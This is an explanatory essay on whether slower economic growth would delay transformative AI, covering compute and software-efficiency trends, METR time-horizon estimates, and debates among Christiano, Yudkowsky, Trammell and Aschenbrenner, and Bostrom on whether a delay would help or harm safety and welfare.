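# Would Slower Economic Growth Delay Transformative AI?

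## What has to grow for transformative AI to arrive

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival mostly extend trends in spending, chips and research that have run for a decade or longer in a growing world economy. Companies pay for AI out of revenue and investors' money, so economic stagnation would presumably delay transformative AI. The length of the delay is harder to estimate, because economic growth is only one of several drivers of AI progress, and its direct contribution is currently small.

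### How the definition moves the date

The definition concerns AI's effects on the world, not its abilities. A system could outperform people at most tasks, which is roughly what researchers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and still not be transformative. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), allows that AGI's effects might be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

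They also describe the opposite case, in which today's abilities transform the economy just by becoming cheap. Even if hardware investment grew more slowly, they argue, better chips and software would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $250,000 worth in six years and just under $1,000 worth in ten. A transformation could then begin without any further breakthrough at the frontier, and someone who dates transformative AI by its effects might say it arrived before AGI.

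Definitions based on ability alone also raise the problem of where to set the threshold. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If two forecasters agree on that trend but one requires a time horizon ten times longer before calling AI transformative, their dates differ by about a year, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. If the doubling time were seven months, their dates would differ by almost two years. A slowdown delays a higher threshold more than a lower one, so any estimate of the delay depends on how far AI is assumed to be from the threshold.

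### Four factors behind effective compute

Compute means the computing operations that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, and its measure is how much less compute reaches the same capability. Multiply compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it and the result is effective compute, which has four factors:

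effective compute = economic output × share of output spent on AI × compute per dollar × software efficiency

The first two together give the dollars, the third turns dollars into operations, and the fourth adjusts for how much each operation achieves.

World output grows by roughly 3% a year. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Nearly all of that growth came from AI taking a larger share of output, and that share grew about 2.4-fold a year. Compute per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Multiplying the growth in investment by the growth in compute per dollar gives 3.75-fold a year, close to the fourfold annual growth in compute for the largest training runs.

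Estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from about threefold to about sixfold. The higher estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts models from different years on one capability scale. Genewein and colleagues use the lower estimate and calculate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. Using the sixfold estimate would give growth of more than twentyfold a year.

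The table uses their cautious figures and shows how the 11.25 would change if one factor stopped growing while the other three kept growing.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth of effective compute if only this factor stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 1.03× | 10.9× |
| Share of output spent on AI | 2.4× | 4.6× |
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 7.5× |
| Software efficiency | 3× | 3.75× |

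On this arithmetic, the pace would barely change even if the world economy stopped growing altogether. But spending cannot rise forever as a share of world output. A share of 1% growing 2.4-fold a year would reach 100% in a little over five years, so growth in spending must slow towards the economy's growth rate well before then. Economic growth therefore hardly matters if transformative AI is two or three years away, but it may matter a great deal if transformative AI is thirty years away.

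The arithmetic also treats the factors as independent, which they are not. A recession might frighten investors and cut the share along with the output. Software also depends on compute, because researchers need experiment compute, which they use to test ideas rather than to train the final model.

Software efficiency is the least intuitive factor, but OpenAI's models illustrate it well. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw language model predicts text, before developers train it further by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss therefore leaves out everything the later training adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's general capability index while o3 scored 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese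 news report on Kaplan's article. A better training method more than made up for o3's weaker base model, although reinforcement learning also uses compute, so some of the gain depended on that.

### The idea-production law

Growth economists have an equation for how research turns into progress, and people who study AI timelines have borrowed it for software:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, in this case software efficiency, and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". E is research effort, meaning the work of human or AI researchers plus the compute for their experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. It usually lies between 0 and 1, because a team of twice the size duplicates some work and so makes less than twice the progress. The exponent β (beta) describes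 how fast ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the earlier ones.

If β were zero, constant effort would yield constant percentage growth. With β equal to 1, the term in A drops out and constant effort adds the same absolute amount every year. A step from 1 to 2 doubles a field's level, while the same step from 10 to 11 raises it by only 10%.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate holds steady only if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom, so in the long run

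growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

This is the main theoretical reason to think that slower growth delays AI. If research effort grows half as fast, software progress eventually halves too. If effort stops growing, software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. But the equation also allows for years of fast progress on a fixed budget if the field is still far from its long-run path.

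When AI systems do the research, better software means more research effort from the same chips, so E rises along with A. If λ is larger than β, and a shortage of compute for experiments does not slow the research, each improvement brings the next one sooner. This is software-only acceleration, in which AI software improves ever faster without more hardware.

### Which kind of slowdown?

People often mean different things by "slower growth." One is a slowdown of the whole economy, in which output grows by, say, 1% a year instead of 3%. This affects AI companies mainly through how much investors and customers spend. The effect might be small if AI is the only sector where investors still expect returns.

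Chip progress can stall even in a booming economy. An article in the magazine Asterisk considered this possibility in about 2023. The cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011, and physical limits on shrinking transistors seemed less than a decade away, although the speed of the processors used for AI was still doubling about every two years. The rate at which memory can feed data to a processor had risen 30-fold in twenty years, while processing speed had risen 90,000-fold. In the article's bleakest scenario, memory became the limit and the world might wait until 2040 for GPT-5. OpenAI released a model of that name in 2025. The name is weak evidence of how much compute went into the model, but the episode suggests caution about using a hardware bottleneck to predict when a capability will arrive, since spending and software can both make up for the bottleneck.

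Software progress can also change pace independently, and it may have sped up in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI.

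In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders will struggle to settle what caused the speed-up. If higher spending caused it, the speed-up would have been smaller in a slower-growing economy.

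### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is existing hardware that would allow a fast advance once better software, or permission to use the hardware, arrives. The term has two senses, and slower growth affects each kind of overhang differently.

A much more efficient algorithm would make the chips already running today's models in data centres more productive, without anyone building another. Slower growth would not remove this potential gain, known as a hardware overhang, because the chips bought in the boom years could still be used until they wear out.

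In the other sense, hardware piles up during a pause. If governments banned large training runs for two years while companies kept increasing their compute 3.75-fold a year, the companies would end the ban with about 14 times as much compute as they had at the start, and could then jump ahead. An economic slump would probably produce much less of this buildup, because companies that are short of money buy fewer chips. So arguments that a pause achieves little because progress catches up afterwards do not automatically apply to slower growth.

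### Where AI stands in December 2026

How much any of this matters depends on how much further AI has to improve, and it has already improved a lot in a short time. METR (2026) calculated from its earlier data that time horizons at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that they were 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

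The exact number of hours is uncertain. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error of that size would change the estimated date of reaching a given horizon by only that much.

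A bigger worry is that benchmark tasks may not resemble real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of the benchmark figure. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled people take, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds a wider gap when agents must succeed 80% of the time. At that success rate, real tasks last about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

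Tasks that call for judgment are harder still for AI systems. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research next also takes judgment, and AI systems would need that skill before they could provide all the research effort in the idea-production law without people.

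People who accept all these figures can still disagree about what slower growth would do. Some think it would change little about what is coming, because even a century's delay would be short compared with human history. Others think the delay would probably be a few years, but that those years matter greatly because of what people could do with them. A third group argues that stagnation could postpone transformative AI indefinitely if spending and research effort stop growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

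## The view that even a century's delay is short

Farming is about 10,000 years old and industry about 250. Transformative AI is by definition a change on the same scale, so it seems fair to measure a delay against that history. If transistors or software had improved more slowly and transformative AI arrived in the 2130s instead of the 2030s, the delay would be about 1% of the time since farming began. Archaeologists cannot date the start of farming in most regions to the nearest century, and few of their conclusions about its effects depend on that precision. Someone studying transformative AI in the year 12,000 might likewise find that a century's difference in its arrival hardly changes their conclusions.

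Nobody seems to have defended in exactly those terms the view that even a century's delay is short. The closest argument is a thought experiment in Christiano's *On progress and prosperity* (2014). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People in the nineteenth century would have lived much better, but afterwards the same things would have happened, "just 100 years sooner". By the same reasoning, a century's delay would be hard on the people who live through it but make little difference to the long run.

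Christiano's argument rests mainly on the premise that progress must eventually run out. Growth of even 0.1% a year, kept up for a million years, would multiply the economy by a number with 435 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. So technology will approach its limits long before humanity has to end, and people living after that point will not care much whether their ancestors got there in 2500 or 2600. The argument is not specifically about AI, and he thinks it would have worked just as well in 1500. *How useful is "Progress"?* (Christiano 2013) had already made the more general point that faster progress changes how soon we reach an outcome, but not which outcome we reach.

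For AI in particular, the best-known argument with a time limit this loose is in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). It argues that human-level AI will exist "before long", that AI more intelligent than any person will follow "soon after", and that vastly more intelligent AI will follow soon after that. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The statistician I. J. Good had predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Because his argument allows centuries, it can hold even if all these predictions are wrong by decades.

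Some critics replied that brains might be too complex to copy. In a 2012 response, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers allowed more time. He estimated that by 2100 scientists should be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. Another century should be enough for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the layout of the brain, and a third would cover the body and its surroundings. Chalmers admits that these are rough guesses, but a one-century delay does little to threaten a conclusion that already allows for several centuries.

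In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects AI to make it possible to settle the galaxy, perhaps starting this century. He then imagines one sceptic who thinks this will take 500 years, and another who expects economic and scientific stagnation, the collapse of today's civilizations and a wait of 100,000 years. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, any two of these dates are less than a pixel apart.

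The neuroscientist Sam Harris reached a similar conclusion without discussing the galaxy. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris (2016) said that "the rate of progress doesn't matter", because any progress is enough if people keep going. Harris and Karnofsky both wanted people who think advanced AI is 50 or 500 years away to take it seriously anyway, but neither tried to estimate how long slower growth would delay it.

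### Calculating the wait

The length of the wait depends on how much improvement is left and how fast it comes. Let R be the factor by which hardware or software must still improve, and suppose it improves G-fold each year. After T years it has improved G^T-fold, so the wait ends when G^T = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = log R / log G

With logarithms to base 10, the top of the fraction is the number of tenfold improvements still needed, and the bottom is the number gained each year. The logarithm makes the century view plausible because, even if the task turns out to be a thousand times harder than anyone thought, it requires only three more tenfold improvements.

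A brain emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a brain's behaviour. Chalmers treats the prospect of building one as the main reason to expect human-level AI, but nobody knows how much detail is enough. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives a range of 10^18 to 10^43 operations a second. The low figure is for simulating neurons as simple units that fire or stay silent, and the high one is for simulating individual molecules. Gwern projects from the trend in supercomputers that they would reach the two speeds in 2019 and 2111, so uncertainty about the requirement by a factor of ten trillion trillion shifts the date by only 92 years.

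Those dates imply a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, or a doubling about every 13 months. That is faster than Moore's law, which usually means that the transistors on a chip double about every two years, because supercomputer builders were also using more and more processors. The same 25 tenfold steps would take 142 years at 1.5-fold a year, the long-run growth in compute per dollar, so a change in trend can matter as much as a very large change in the requirement.

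The top of Gwern's range is probably much too high. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that participants in a workshop on brain emulation considered three levels of detail most plausible. Those levels need 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations a second. On Gwern's trend, computers would get from the lowest to the highest in 26 years, or in 52 years at half that rate. Experts have not become much more certain since. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still describes hardware needs as "radically uncertain" and cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30, which computers would take 55 years to cross on Gwern's trend. Besides fast enough computers, an emulation would require scientists to scan a brain and work out what the scan meant.

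These figures may be a poor guide to today's AI systems, which are not emulations. Gwern points out that AI designed from scratch could need far less computing power, if efficient algorithms exist that evolution never found. Slower hardware progress would delay emulation more than designed AI, while slower software progress would delay designed AI more. A slowdown would probably have to affect both hardware and software to postpone human-level AI by a century.

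### A slowdown since 1956, and one that starts now

If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, the wait stretches from T years to T/f. Subtracting the original wait gives

delay = T × (1/f − 1)

At half the old rate, f is 0.5 and the delay equals the time that would have remained at the old rate. Here, "half the rate" means that the logarithm grows half as fast, so something that doubled every two years would double every four.

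AI became a research field in 1956, 70 years ago. If hardware and software had improved at half their actual rate since then, AI would reach its present state in 2096, 70 years late, and today's computers and algorithms would be roughly those of 1991. For a delay of exactly a century, 70 years of progress would have to take 170 years. Progress would then run at about 41% of its actual rate (70/170), and computers and algorithms in 2026 would be roughly those of 1985.

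Such a world is fairly easy to imagine. At 41% of the usual rate, the number of transistors on a chip would double every 4.9 years, which is still about 15% growth a year. Gwern notes that American governments subsidized semiconductor research during the Cold War because they saw computers as an advantage over the Soviet Union. Without that rivalry, progress might have been much slower. By the idea-production law, slower growth in research effort would eventually have slowed software progress in the same proportion.

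A slowdown that starts now would cause a much shorter delay than an earlier one, because less progress remains to be slowed. For illustration, if transformative AI were five years away at the present rate, halving the rate would delay it by five years, and cutting the rate to 41% of its present level would delay it by seven. The table gives the same calculations for longer waits.

| Years left at the old rate | Delay at half the rate | Delay at 41% of the rate | Rate that would cause a century's delay |
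|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 years | 100 years | 41% |
| 30 | 30 years | 43 years | 23% |
| 10 | 10 years | 14 years | 9% |
| 5 | 5 years | 7 years | 5% |

Even halving the exponential growth rate of effective compute would be a severe slowdown. On the cautious estimate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, it would then grow about 3.4-fold a year, slightly slower than if software stopped improving. If transformative AI were five years away, delaying it by a century would require that growth to fall to about 12% a year. But if the world economy stopped growing and AI's share of output kept rising as before, transformative AI would arrive only about three weeks late.

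The less progress remains before transformative AI, therefore, the shorter the delay from a slowdown. A century is a reasonable estimate of the delay if growth had been slower since the 1950s, but a poor one for a slump beginning in 2027, unless transformative AI is still many decades away or progress almost stops.

### Steady growth and a delay that ends

These calculations all assume a constant growth rate. Growth under Moore's law was close to constant for sixty years, but Gwern argues that those years were unusually favourable. The main chip-making countries had no major wars, and governments helped to pay for the research. Over longer periods, technology has often stagnated or gone backwards. Ming China gave up its great sea expeditions, and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms. This is a problem for the century view, which is most persuasive to people who think in thousands of years,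 the timescale over which steady exponential growth is least plausible.

Software is harder to forecast than hardware. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck to AI, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and concluded that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. If researchers are missing an idea, we can't use a formula for steady improvement to predict when someone will have it. The formula is more useful now that researchers can estimate how fast software efficiency grows, but those estimates don't rule out another missing idea.

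The view that a century's delay is short also assumes that the delay will end. Harris argues that intelligence is so valuable that people will keep improving their machines unless something destroys civilization. That seems plausible for a rich world with many competing companies and governments. But AI could improve every year and never become transformative if the improvements shrank quickly enough, just as the sum of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never exceeds 2.

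The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection to Chalmers's argument about the gains in intelligence from one generation of AI to the next. Chalmers replied that he stipulates a minimum size for each gain. The century view depends on a similar minimum for each year's progress, and stipulating that minimum does not show that actual progress will meet it.

Chalmers predicts AI within centuries only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, such as catastrophes, lack of interest and resource limitations. Becoming too poor to build better computers might count as a resource limitation, so his argument cannot show that economic stagnation would cause only a finite delay. The main question for people who think stagnation might put transformative AI out of reach is whether growth could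 slow that much.

### Short compared with what?

A century is 1% of the time since farming began, but it is 40% of the industrial era and longer than AI has existed as a field. Almost no one lives that long, so such a delay would mean that nearly everyone alive today misses the possible benefits of superintelligence, which Chalmers says include a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty. About 60 million people now die each year, and at that rate six billion would die over a century.

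People who hold something like the century view mostly accept this. Karnofsky concedes that a later date would make the matter less urgent for the present generation. Christiano agrees that faster progress is a dominant consideration for anyone who cares only about people living in the next 100 years, or perhaps even the next 500. He disagrees with people who claim to value all future lives about equally and still put economic growth first.

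*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, rather than disagreements about the technologies. That seems right here, since two people could agree that transformative AI will arrive in 2130 and still disagree about whether that is soon.

Counting in calendar years also hides how much more happens in a modern century. In the economist Robin Hanson's thought experiment about a world without the industrial revolution, the economy doubles only once every thousand years. At 3% growth it doubles about every 23 years, so a century now contains as many doublings as more than 4,000 years at the slower pace. By that measure, a century's delay looks long. But if growth slowed to 1% a year, output would rise only 2.7-fold in a century instead of 19-fold. A century's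 delay caused by slow growth would therefore contain less change than a century at today's pace, which gives some support to the view that it would be short.

Christiano's claim that only the date changes also has a weakness, because the timing of some dangers doesn't depend on what people do. A reader commenting on *On progress and prosperity* gave the examples of asteroids, supervolcanoes and contact with aliens. If progress were slower, people would face them with worse technology. Christiano put the combined chance of such events at under 0.01% a year, or under 1% over a century. That is small, although 1% is a lot if the loss would be permanent. He thinks most of the serious risks come from human activity, and slower progress would tend to postpone those too.

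Slower growth might not postpone everything equally, however. In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson argues against Chalmers that calling something "soon" is often not enough without comparing it with another relevant process. If a doctor says a cancer will kill you soon, you care whether it will do so before someone finds a cure or before your children grow up. Hanson might not mind the cancer growing ten times faster than expected if the other processes went a hundred times faster.

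Hanson objected to Chalmers that intelligence would grow enormously even without AI. Chalmers replied that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years, so intelligence would still grow much faster if AI arrived within centuries. A century's delay to AI can likewise be judged by what else would happen during it. One possibility is research on AI safety. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks slower growth would help that research by giving it more time.

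## The view that slower growth buys years that matter

Yudkowsky (2013) set out this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* FAI stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. Yudkowsky expected the long-run future to depend on whether researchers worked out how to build safe AI before someone built unsafe AI. He thought growth would be good for the world if technology were instead going to keep advancing steadily.

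He assumed that growth speeds up work on both safe and unsafe AI, but not equally. Safe AI, as he saw it, needs a theory of how a system can rewrite itself without losing its goals. The insights in such a theory build on one another, so researchers have to develop them in order. Different teams can develop parts of an unsafe AI at the same time, and it probably gains more from computing power. Extra people and money therefore help unsafe AI more, and slower growth gives safety researchers more time.

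Suppose that safe AI needs twenty insights, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before, while unsafe AI needs 1,000 years of work that any number of researchers can share. With 100 researchers, unsafe AI arrives in ten years, a decade before safe AI. If a slower economy supports only 40 researchers, unsafe AI takes 25 years, and safe AI arrives five years before it.

Yudkowsky said he would prefer worlds in which the default deadline was 2055 instead of 2035. In 2013, the extra twenty years would have nearly doubled the time left, from 22 years to 42, though they are a tiny fraction of the time since farming began. That delay would have required AI to progress at about half its expected speed. Moving the same deadline now would require slowing progress to about 30% of the expected speed, because 2035 is only eight years away.

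He wanted to know whether a conscientious person who happened to get a chance to raise growth should take it. He did not recommend causing a recession, which he thought would probably achieve little and carry its own risks.

### Would safety research slow down too?

Some readers replied that a weaker economy also slows safety research, and that slowing both kinds of research equally doesn't change which AI arrives first. In the example, if each insight also took 2.5 times as long, unsafe AI would still arrive first, after 25 years, and safe AI would take 50. So Yudkowsky's argument works only if a chain of insights takes about as many years in a poor world as in a rich one.

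Katja Grace, who later helped found AI Impacts, disputed this in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. She argued that if the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have shared, and fewer projects pass to a newcomer who has to start from scratch. Even self-driving cars and better coffee lids give people more time to think. Growth should therefore make research less parallel, which would help safety if safety work does depend on long chains of insight.

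The main question is whether growth adds AI researchers or makes each one more productive. Grace saw no obvious reason for the number of researchers to change much, whereas Yudkowsky expected a wealthier planet to have more of them. Both effects could be real, but conveniences such as a coffee lid can save each researcher only a little time, while a booming industry can multiply its staff. The increase in researchers is therefore probably the larger effect, unless AI assistants start to do much of the thinking.

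Another reader pointed out that chip research already had plenty of money in 2013 and safety research had very little. A little extra funding might therefore have done more for safety than for chips, even if safety work was harder to divide among people.

### How many premises does the argument need?

Christiano, who joined the discussion, thought the argument needed too many things to be true at once:

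1. Whether AI is safe or unsafe matters more for future welfare than anything else.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant AI work is already under way.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how AI keeps its goals stable.
4. That theory is hard mainly because its steps have to come in sequence.
5. A 1% boost to this year's economy has a noticeable effect on how parallel the relevant AI work is.

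He didn't see how anyone could defend giving any of these five premises more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all five are true at less than 1%. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance, that figure would be about 3%. He added that the harm from growth would be quite small even if all five were true.

Yudkowsky objected that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing many supposedly necessary steps and leaving out the other routes to it. He said such a list could have made the moon landing look impossible. He gave the first premise odds of between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in its favor, and thought the second didn't matter. He treated the third and fourth as one premise, at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and gave the fifth at least 10 to 1. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities as if the premises were independent gives roughly 50% to 70%, so the two men disagreed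 much more about the premises than about whether to multiply them. A reader who searched the psychology literature found that people give different estimates when someone breaks a question into parts, but found no evidence showing which estimate is better.

Christiano also gave reasons to favor faster growth. Like natural disasters, aging does not speed up when the economy grows faster, and wars and accidents probably speed up less than research does. A faster-growing world would therefore go through fewer wars before reaching any given technology. It would also have better education and public debate, which might help someone deciding whether to run a risky AI system make the correct choice to wait.

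Yudkowsky replied that growth would only bring that person to the decision sooner, with fewer years of theory to draw on. He thought it would be cleaner to ask whether a world that had reached its 2013 level of development by 2003 would have been better prepared for AI. The debate made him less sure that it would have been worse prepared, but he did not change his mind. He and Christiano still disagreed, partly about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that little else would matter, which Christiano thought unlikely.

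Christiano's doubts about the second premise were fair in 2013, but they are less convincing now that companies spend enormous sums on AI work. He had asked whether economic progress in 1600 or 1800 mattered mainly through its effect on AI work, and argued that such direct effects shrink the further away the AI work is. The third premise, however, looks weaker than it did, because much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models, which need compute and which several teams can run at once.

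### More growth, less time in danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), an economist and an AI investor, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. By existential risk they mean the chance that people ever cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of welfare.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the mathematics in an earlier version. Let δ be the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per year, and suppose that it depends on the level of technology. Cumulative risk X is the sum of δ over all future years, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). At each level of technology,

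risk = hazard per year × years spent at that level

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the risk incurred there. If progress stops altogether, civilization stays at one level indefinitely. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Going back to the world of 1924, which may have been safer than today's, would mean living through the nuclear standoffs again.

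The other benefit of growth in their model is that richer people pay more for safety. Let A be the highest consumption that technology allows, and x the fraction of it that people keep instead of giving it up for safety. The hazard is then

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous technology makes the world, and β measures how much sacrifice helps. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that put all its further gains into safety would become safer. At first people are poor and keep everything, and the hazard rises. Later they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they give up more of it and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some find the same pattern in pollution.

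The hazard has to fall fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. In this model, that happens only if extra consumption loses its value so quickly that a person's wellbeing approaches a ceiling as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is realistic and cite economic evidence for it.

In their example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilization has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, ten years without growth would lower it by about 0.65 points. That loss is small enough that if a ten-year delay also reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, the gain would outweigh it.

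Their result is weaker for dangers that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. According to a passage of the 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, faster growth increases this kind of risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. As a simplified case with both kinds of danger, suppose each year carries a background risk s, plus a risk cg² from developing technology at speed g. One unit of progress takes 1/g years, so its total risk is s/g + cg, which is lowest at g = √(s/c). Growth slower than that makes people poorer and increases their total risk.

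### Which assumptions matter for AI?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that growth speeds up everything that affects the hazard. They also give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology, while safety tools improve only with time, in proportion to (1 + t)², where t is years from now. If technology grows more slowly than t, civilization might survive, but if it grows faster than t, catastrophe is certain. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's view of AI. The two sides could accept the same equations and disagree only about whether growth speeds up safety research.

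They also assume that governments respond well to danger, or eventually will. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. That worry seems especially serious for AI, because a company or country that slows down for safety may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

Timing is also a problem. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when most people worried about AI were thinking of the next 20 to 100. The reader added that faster growth seemed to increase the risk of extinction over the first century. In the later example, people make no sacrifices for safety during the next 25 years, so transformative AI could easily arrive before greater wealth starts to reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell chose some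 of their numbers to make the graph clear, so the 25 years are not a forecast.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about growth across the whole economy, and they explicitly say it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. 2PM nevertheless treats it as a case against pausing technology. The model gives a reason to regret a long recession, but it is much less informative about a slowdown confined to AI.

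### The people who die while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, compared with 40 without it.

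Waiting can still be better if it makes the launch safer. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. The death rate is m₀ = 1/40 a year before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some results.

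| Chance of catastrophe today | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, unless the danger is extreme, and very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom finds that the best delay is typically less than ten years.

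In his more detailed models, the timing of the delay also matters. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after researchers have a system capable of AGI to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A weak economy would mostly add time before the system exists, when he expects each year to do less for safety. Yudkowsky's argument depends on those earlier years, because he thought the theory would take a long time to develop.

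The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Another critic pointed out that, under the 97% threshold, it would also be acceptable to kill 97% of people with certainty so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a reply to one critic, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. His earlier work showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations also count.

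### What are twenty years worth?

None of these writers estimates how long slower growth would delay AI. Yudkowsky gave twenty years as an example of what he would prefer, Bostrom treats the launch date mostly as a choice, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not model AI separately. The writers disagree mainly about whether a delay would be good.

Bostrom's basic model can estimate how Yudkowsky's twenty years would affect life expectancy. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, waiting twenty years raises the average person's life expectancy from 700 years to about 810. If the chance starts at 20%, the same wait lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 840, because so many people die before the AI is launched.

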